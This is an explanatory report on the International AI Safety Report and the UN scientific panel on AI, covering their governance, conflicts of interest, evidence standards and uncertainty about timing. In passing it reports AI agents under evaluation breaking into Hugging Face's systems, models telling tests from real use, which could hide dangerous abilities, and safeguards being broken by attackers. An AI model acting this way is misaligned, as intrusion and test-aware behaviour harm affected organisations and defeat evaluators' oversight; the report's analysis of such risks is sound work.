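# International scientific assessments of frontier AI risk and how they treat uncertainty about timing

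## What are international scientific assessments of AI risk, and which ones exist?

An international scientific assessment of AI risk is a report in which experts from many countries judge what existing research shows about the dangers of advanced AI, so that governments have a common account to work from. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The Safety Report is a series that began after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and its chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN Panel has 40 members, appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

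Governments want these panels to tell them how soon AI systems might become dangerous in ways that are hard to reverse. The panels have to address this question even though they can't answer it well from existing research, and what they can offer depends partly on what kind of document an assessment is.

### What makes a document an assessment

The usual model for international assessments of AI risk is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research and does none of its own. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a large machine learning conference do similar work, describes the IPCC's procedure. Working groups revise their drafts repeatedly, outside experts review each report over several rounds, and a Summary for Policymakers presents the findings in a form officials can use. The IPCC has completed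 six main reports in 37 years. For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that even a yearly report is too slow, because significant changes in the field can take months and sometimes weeks.

In this report, an assessment is a panel's collective judgement of existing research, written to inform governments. A literature review also summarises existing research, but the researchers who write it usually choose the question themselves, and no government has requested it or nominated anyone to check it. In a forecasting survey, researchers ask people for numbers, such as the year by which an AI system will manage some task, and publish the spread of replies. This creates new data, which an assessment panel may then use. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts from work with the Forecasting Research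 Institute, which runs such surveys, and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

People who sign an open letter support its demand, but they may interpret the evidence quite differently from one another. For example, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described a letter from summer 2026 that called for action on the economic disruption AI might soon cause. Both assessment panels, by contrast, refrain from recommending particular policies.

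Companies also publish risk reports on their own models. The employees who write them often have access to tests and records that outsiders never see, but their employer has a financial stake in the conclusions. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", which describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues include these frameworks in their assessment and observe that developers have incentives to withhold important information. An international panel is therefore more independent than a company's safety team but less well informed about the newest models.

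Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. In his view, institutions that work between science and government lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

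### General-purpose AI, the frontier, and how people test it

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas older software typically did one job. Chatbots are a familiar example. Bengio and colleagues also count image and video generators, some robot controllers, and AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out several steps with little supervision. They count programs that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecules as well, because researchers can adapt these to various other problems.

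Developers build these systems with deep learning. They feed very large amounts of text, images or other data through layers of connected units, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. They then refine the model for particular abilities, a stage called post-training. Much of the progress in 2025 came from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

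Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, because they do not write its abilities as instructions and cannot determine them from its design. New abilities sometimes appear that developers did not predict.

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Safety Report uses Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 2,500 very hard questions in over 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of them correctly, and by August 2025 the best models managed about 26%, according to the October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. The update also reports a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the leading figure for a set of software and reasoning tasks rose from 18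 minutes to over two hours in a year. The figure depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Safety Report's 2026 edition put the coding tasks that agents could complete "reliably" at about half an hour of a programmer's time. These numbers describe systems from 2025 or earlier and are now out of date, but the ways of measuring are still in use.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the term refers to different systems from year to year. An assessment of frontier AI starts to go out of date as soon as a developer releases a more capable system.

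Test scores may also overstate or understate what a system can do. Exam questions can leak into the training data, so that a model has in effect seen the answers. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, the scores of reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) fell by as much as 65% when the researchers reworded the questions. Most tests are in English. Real work is also messier than an exam, and systems that do well on benchmarks have often done poorly on realistic office tasks. The 2026 edition calls this difference the evaluation gap, and it mostly makes systems look more useful than they are. But the same edition reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

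### The Safety Report, from Bletchley to the second edition

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments present declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", naming misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control. They also mandated an evidence base to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, and Britain commissioned the work. An interim report came out in May 2024, the month of the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris.

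Bengio's team added shorter "Key Updates" between editions. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a press release from Bengio's office, the first appeared on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. In November the team covered safeguards, and reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still break a model's protections in roughly half of cases. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but there was little evidence on how well the frameworks worked.

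The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), in time for a summit in India later that month. More than 100 experts took part, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments and international organisations. The edition draws only on evidence from before December 2025.

### The UN Panel

The UN took a slower, more formal route. A High-Level Advisory Body set up by the Secretary-General spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI. According to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, it concluded that governments needed scientifically grounded facts and recommended a panel. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN member states committed to creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's home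 page. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly intergovernmental meeting to receive the panel's reports. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, after a vote in the Assembly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March and released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Minkara had expected the panel's first annual report at the Dialogue. In four months the panel could produce only a preliminary report, and it promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. In its press release, the UN called the preliminary report the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Safety Report had already gone through two full editions by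 then, so the UN's claim holds only if "global" means a mandate from the whole UN membership and if one counts the opportunities as well as the risks.

The panel publishes thematic briefs on emerging issues between its annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September 2026. The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Few assessment bodies in any field have examined a single event so quickly. The panel released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it at their September meetings in New York.

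A second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, followed in November. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) dates it to 22 November, while the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) library entry, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November. The panel argued that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for instance by adapting openly available ones. It also found that in some languages with little training data, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English.

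The brief was meant for the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* that its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If both timetables hold, that report will reach governments about halfway through the year Guterres gave them.

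### How the two bodies differ

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Scope | General-purpose AI; in the 2026 edition, its "emerging risks" | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except in the military domain |
| Output so far | Interim report (May 2024), full editions (January 2025, February 2026), two Key Updates (October and November 2025) | Preliminary Report (July 2026), two thematic briefs (September and November 2026) |
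| Still to come | No date in the 2026 edition for a third | First comprehensive report, 2027 |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports |

The first full edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental effects of AI. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because the UN Panel was about to take up the broader questions. The 2026 edition still covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems and loss of control, as well as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Bengio and colleagues chose these subjects partly because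 the science on them is thin, so the edition's many admissions of uncertainty are in part a result of the selection, which matters to anyone who reads it as a guide to AI risk in general.

The UN Panel sorts its findings into seven domains, including education and health, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and it covers frontier risks alongside these. Its remit is limited to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons, for example; governments discuss those in other UN forums. The panel can still write about criminals who misuse civilian systems, or about civilian systems that escape their operators' control.

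The two bodies overlap on that last subject. Agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because both draw on much of the same research and Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

### Narrower collective statements

Scientists have also issued joint documents that cover less ground. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants in April 2025, builds on the Safety Report. It lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use.

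The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings, held since October 2023, at which leading Chinese and Western scientists agree on short statements. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

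## Who writes the reports, and who decides what they say?

How much weight a finding deserves, and how far any government stands behind it, depends partly on who chose the wording. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 could agree on a short statement among themselves. The 2026 Safety Report had many more contributors, most of whom could comment on the text but not decide what it said.

### From first draft to final text

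Bengio chairs the Safety Report and leads its writing team. The team for the 2026 edition included two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 other writers. Most of them work at universities and think tanks, and a few at specialist organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The team first sends early drafts to outside specialists in each subject, then combines the chapters into a single draft for a much wider review. This draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees of governments and international organisations; to 24 senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; and to representatives of 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations. The writers and the chair go through the comments and adopt those they consider appropriate.

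The nominees who read the draft cannot block a sentence. According to Bengio and colleagues, they gave "technical feedback only", while the writers, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists among the nominees France's national coordinator for AI, a Sony employee nominated by Japan, and several university professors. A government that nominates someone gets an early look at the draft, and its nominee is expected to share and promote the findings in their own country, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel.

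The UK government first set out the chair's powers in February 2024, before the interim report. Its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the report's scope, on who joined the writing group, and on the content, down to the wording. Those rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and were meant to be reviewed before any later report. In the 2026 edition Bengio still has "ultimate responsibility", but discretion over the content is described as joint. If the chair and the writers disagreed, the chair would prevail under the 2024 rules, but it is unclear who would under the 2026 description.

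The British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright. It also agreed with the participating countries to run the secretariat until they find it a permanent international home (UK government, 2025). For the 2026 edition, nine of the secretariat's staff came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, collects the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim report and the 2025 edition that Britain had agreed to complete independence for the scientists. But because civil servants are so close to the drafting, outsiders have good reason to want the comments and edits published, which the 2024 rules do not require.

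### Where disagreement goes

The chair's authority matters most when the experts disagree. Under the 2024 rules, he and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the nominees, and he decided if they could not reach it. Nominees who still objected to the near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, so a government's nominee could record a dissent without holding up the report.

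The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a one-page section called "Differing views" after the chair's closing note. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section.

That is weak evidence that the nominees agreed. Some may have used footnotes, or decided a formal dissent was not worth the trouble. In the 2025 edition, the 96 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The disagreements usually appear in the main text, without the names of those who disagree. In the interim report's summary, for example, some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. A minister reading this learns that opinions vary widely, but not how many of the 75 contributors held either view.

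### How the UN chose 40 people

Governments had their main say over the UN Panel when it was formed. An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN assessed candidates on expertise, sought a balance of disciplines, regions and gender, included candidates from both developing and developed countries, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

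The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They have the UN legal status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They prepared their first report over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Three staff of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. Another nine people from UN bodies, such as the human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs.

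The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content in a disclaimer as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This rule probably made it possible for 40 people from very different fields to publish anything by July. However, nobody outside the panel can tell whether one member or fifteen objected to a particular finding, and the disclaimer doesn't specify how much agreement counts as "broad".

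Soon after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had smoothed over disagreements its mandate requires it to document (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They want the panel to print competing scientific views with the basis for each, and to explain how it treats minority positions. The panel itself says its mandate covers disagreements, so the objection is hard to dismiss, although the panel had very little time to write up the differences among 40 people.

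No UN office reviews or approves the panel's findings. The panel's account of how it wrote the Preliminary Report mentions no outside peer review, only wider consultation with external experts afterwards. The Safety Report is clearly stronger on this point, because dozens of outsiders read each full edition before publication.

The UN supplies the secretariat, and governments were wary of that during the negotiations. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that UN agencies with AI mandates often compete for money and influence. Member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. The head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and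 colleagues would like a formal barrier between the two because the office has its own policy mandate.

### What governments approve at the IPCC

Governments have far more control at the IPCC. They help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Experts still assess the evidence and draft the report itself.

Government approval makes a report harder for governments to disown, because an official who accepted a sentence in the approval session will find it awkward to dispute it in a later negotiation. But approval also gives any government with a strong interest in a finding a chance to weaken it before publication. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of funding. Approval is also slow, and Oweke reports that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

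When the UK government announced the Safety Report's principles in 2024, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. It left out the IPCC's government approval session, which was probably unavoidable because AI assessments go out of date so quickly. Without such a session, Bengio's team can publish findings that some governments dislike, but no government has committed itself to anything in the report. Although British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, its disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

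The UN Panel has a stronger political mandate than the Safety Report, but governments have no more control over its text. This was deliberate, and some governments resisted it. In the negotiations, Oweke's bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

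The resolution that came out of these talks did not set the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides on conflicts of interest, report approval and the role of experts. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out these rules without guidance from governments. In February 2026, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

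The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while governments were negotiating, suggested another option, in which a committee of experts would draft the annual report and an advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Readers could then have seen political objections in the footnotes, and the experts would not have had to negotiate their wording. A council limited to footnotes might still have delayed the report, but probably by weeks rather than years.

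### The countries that stayed out

The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic.

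The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The UN replies that the panel cannot regulate anything, because it sets no rules and its reports prescribe no policy. This addresses her complaint about regulation but not her broader complaint that AI is outside the UN's mandate.

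Ukraine supports the panel but abstained because of one member. Its representative said that the expert Russia nominated had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

The United States is also missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce was the American nominee for both the interim report and the 2025 edition. The rest of the list is unchanged from 2025, with 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the change. Any connection to the objections that American diplomats raised at the UN would be a guess, as those concerned the UN's mandate and not the Safety Report.

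American experts still take part in large numbers. Several of the 2026 writers work at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities, American companies reviewed the draft, and two of the UN Panel's members are American. But neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has a connection to the US government, which has the most direct authority over frontier developers. According to the UN Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. China put forward an adviser for the Safety Report and has two nationals on the UN Panel.

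### Companies, donors and contracts

An assessment written without consulting AI companies would contain more mistakes, but the companies have an interest in how it describes their products. The interim report's acknowledgements name no AI company. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI joined for the 2026 edition and Zhipu dropped out, leaving no mainland Chinese developer among the company reviewers.

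Company reviewers, like other outside reviewers, can comment, but the writers decide what the report says. This is a real safeguard, but outsiders have to take it on trust because there is no public record of what each company asked for. Civil society reviewers are not fully independent of the writers. SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment are all listed as reviewing organisations, and each also has someone on the writing team.

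Some members of the UN Panel are company employees, and they have a say over the text. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft. Oweke counts four of the 40 members as working mainly for big American technology firms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have excluded people with direct ties to industry or government from the main expert committee and allowed at most three people with industry ties in each working group. Four members are too few to control a consensus, but the "broad consensus" rule makes it impossible to see where they might have influenced one.

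The panel's funding has drawn sharper criticism. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems it assesses. Ahmed also reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article appeared on 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents.

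Public documents show at least one such tie. The Preliminary Report thanks four donors, without whom the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities": the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The Guardian, another recipient of its money, disclosed the investment in a note that the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, quotes in an article critical of the newspaper. So an investor in Anthropic helped to pay for a panel that assesses frontier AI, which is a conflict of interest in the ordinary meaning of the term, whether or not it affected the report.

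There is no sign so far that donors have influenced the panel's reports. The September brief covered a serious security failure at OpenAI, which does not look like a favour to the industry, although an investor in a rival company would have no reason to object. Tucker and colleagues, who raised the question of donors in July, stressed that they had found no evidence of capture. They complained that the panel had named its donors without disclosing the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and in-kind help. They propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can match one donor's money to a particular report. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, added a note that it too had received Omidyar grants.

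The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), the UN assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. The public can't read the declarations, but Tucker and colleagues think it should be able to, as with the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of its experts' forms. The IPCC also keeps individual forms confidential, but it has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues would add a similar committee to the UN panel.

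Kahl's main subject is Bengio, who holds several posts connected by British public money. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with the report's chair. There was a practical case for the award, since the report needed researchers who answered to Bengio, and Mila could employ them. Officials carried out the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

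Bengio also sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. It did not answer the part of the same question that asked what interests board members had declared and whether any had recused themselves. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. He is concerned that each office checks its own decision and nobody has shown that they considered how the posts interact. This matters for the Safety Report because one government department sponsors the report, staffs most of its secretariat and funds other work by its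 chair.

### A chair who campaigns

Bengio also takes public positions on AI. He has addressed the UN Security Council, and on 8 October 2026 he published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Critics object that someone who publicly urges this should not lead an assessment that promises to be neutral on policy. The companies whose products he assesses may well doubt that he will treat them fairly, and a government that dislikes a finding can cite the essay as a reason to ignore it.

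Formally, the duty of neutrality applies to the reports. The 2024 rules forbid policy recommendations in the text but don't require the chair to keep quiet, and the Safety Report carries a disclaimer separating its content from his personal views. Members of the UN Panel likewise serve as individuals. In practice, few researchers with enough standing to lead such a project lack strong opinions about AI, and readers can allow for those opinions more easily when they are public.

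These answers work better for the UN Panel than for the Safety Report. Bengio is one of the panel's 40 members, who elected him and Ressa as co-chairs, and the UN describes the co-chairs' job as facilitating the group's work. At the Safety Report, he appointed the writers and, at least under the 2024 rules, made the final decision on every sentence. The October essay may not overlap with that role, because Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and found no renewal.

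Reviewers can spot a slanted sentence more easily than a slanted choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues observe that the priorities in the UN Panel's Preliminary Report resemble the research agendas of the panel's prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. Because the panel has not published an account of how it ranked its topics, neither the panel nor its critics can show whether Bengio's views shaped the list.

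## How do the panels gather and weigh evidence?

Readers can check the panels' choice of sources only slightly more easily than their choice of topics. The Safety Report and the UN's Preliminary Report both have long reference lists but say little about how the panels found those studies or why they left others out.

### What counts as evidence

Both panels accept a wide range of published material. For the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues used articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, working papers by economists, surveys by consultancies, and many preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They also used system cards, in which a company describes a new model and its own tests of it.

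If the Safety Report had accepted only peer-reviewed studies, it would probably have had to leave out the main measure of how quickly AI agents are improving. That measure comes from a study of time horizons by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR posted the study in March 2025, and the Safety Report repeatedly cites that version. By July 2026, the UN Panel could cite the version in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference.

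Bengio and colleagues call the evidence "uneven". There is now strong empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that future systems may pose, they have to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies, and theoretical analysis. A laboratory study can show that a model disobeys instructions in a situation the researchers constructed, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. A theoretical argument gives reasons to expect a behaviour that perhaps nobody has observed yet. Most of what the panels can tell governments about the timing of severe dangers comes from these weaker kinds of evidence.

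The UN Panel does not sort its evidence in this way. The 386 references in its report include news stories and company announcements as well as journal articles, and readers have to look up each one to judge its strength. Some statements have no reference. For example, the panel writes in its section on agents that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but cites nothing in that paragraph. It cites research on deception and on agents elsewhere, but readers can't tell which of these studies persuaded it.

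### The asterisk

The Safety Report marks industry-affiliated references with an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues define these as papers published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of their authors affiliated with one. The mark is useful because so much basic information comes from developers. In the edition's table of general-purpose AI systems, eleven of the twelve language models have an asterisked source. The exception is Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model.

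However, the writers do not seem to apply their definition consistently. The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, has no asterisk, although it came from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Neither does the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models. Company preprints usually have one, so the writers may have decided that peer review made the warning unnecessary, but their definition doesn't include that exception. It also doesn't cover papers with a minority of company authors, or academic work that a company paid for. Anyone who counts asterisks will therefore underestimate how much of the evidence comes from industry.

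The UN Panel has no equivalent mark. In its reference list, Anthropic's account of its own model looks the same as a university study.

### A date limit without search rules

Medical researchers often use a systematic review to find out whether a treatment works. They usually decide in advance which databases and search terms to use and what criteria a study must meet to be included. They publish these rules with their results, report how many studies they rejected and why, and rate the rest for likely bias. Another team could repeat the search and should find much the same papers.

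The panels' assessments are looser expert syntheses. In their introduction and their account of the process, Bengio and colleagues describe the rounds of review and give a date limit, but no search terms or inclusion rules. The limit is December 2025, with at least one exception, the technical report on the V3.2 model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek posted that month. The UN Panel describes its meetings and its plans for consultation, but gives no cut-off date or method for finding studies. Its sources include a news story from 1 June 2026, a month before publication.

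Without search rules, readers can't check whether the writers chose studies fairly. For instance, Bengio and colleagues say that many studies confirm that AI raises productivity, and cite three. They then describe a METR study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed it was making them faster. The writers call the evidence "inconclusive", which seems reasonable, but readers can't see how many other studies they considered, or how much weight they gave the METR result and why. This is a bigger problem on subjects where people already suspect the writers of favouring alarming or reassuring studies.

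Strict rules would also have serious drawbacks. The best evidence about a new model may be the company's system card and an outside evaluator's web page, and academic databases contain neither. A full search and screening can take many months, by which time the models in the studies may be obsolete. Rules that suit clinical trials would exclude most of the available work on loss of control, and a minister might take the short list of studies as a sign that the risk is small. Experts can also recognise when a result no longer applies to current systems, whereas a fixed rule would admit it. A systematic review of the whole subject is therefore probably impractical, but the panels could still publish their search methods for narrower questions, such as how often models detect that they are being tested.

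The Safety Report discusses evidence gaps in each section instead of formally grading studies. In the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues observe that the field has no widely accepted way to classify AI abilities and no comprehensive, up-to-date review, only "static snapshots" such as their own report. The fixed format helps because every section has to cover what isn't known, even when there is a good deal to report.

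The UN Panel gives a single list of gaps near the end of its report. The list covers seven areas, including productivity, jobs, the environment, and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons. It omits the pace of AI progress and loss of control, even though the panel says elsewhere in the report that keeping increasingly capable agents controllable is an unsolved problem. The panel offers the list only as examples, so the omission doesn't mean it considers these questions settled. But an official who used the list as a guide to the main uncertainties would miss two of the most important.

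### Evidence that ages in months

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a chair's note added at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He saw the results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

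The note kept the report from being out of date when it appeared, but its evidence was thinner than the main text's because it relied on a company's announcement of an unreleased model. The note's chart plots o3 at its announcement date and the other models at their release dates, which makes the latest progress look slightly steeper than it would if every model were plotted by the same kind of date. Bengio cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed in real use, and none that confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

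The Key Updates of October and November 2025 let Bengio's team do the same thing more regularly. The October update reached governments almost four months before the second edition of 2026, but its figures were soon out of date too. By the time the UN Panel wrote its report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from the update's 26% to 45%. The evidence in the second edition is itself now a year old.

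The UN Panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. In July 2026 it listed likely subjects, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first two briefs, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and on capacity-building, covered none of these. This flexibility is useful when events move quickly, but a brief about something that happened a few weeks earlier can't summarise much research, because hardly any exists. Such a brief is closer to expert commentary than to an assessment, so governments should probably give it less weight on general questions.

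### Companies hold most of the test data

Developers' own tests of unreleased models would be some of the best evidence for judgements about timing, but outsiders see little of it. In its report for the United Nations, the panel explains that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but otherwise government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

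A panel often learns about a capability some time after a company has achieved it. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UN Panel's account of the model draws on Anthropic's own reports and on figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These figures are a helpful check on Anthropic's claims, but Mozilla could produce them only because it had access to the model. A panel without access has to date the advance from the announcement and can't tell how long the company had known about it.

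Some of the Safety Report's findings depend on companies in a similar way. The Safety Report says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This shows that the companies took the possibility seriously, but without the full test results, an outsider can't tell whether a model came close to giving dangerous help or was merely hard to test.

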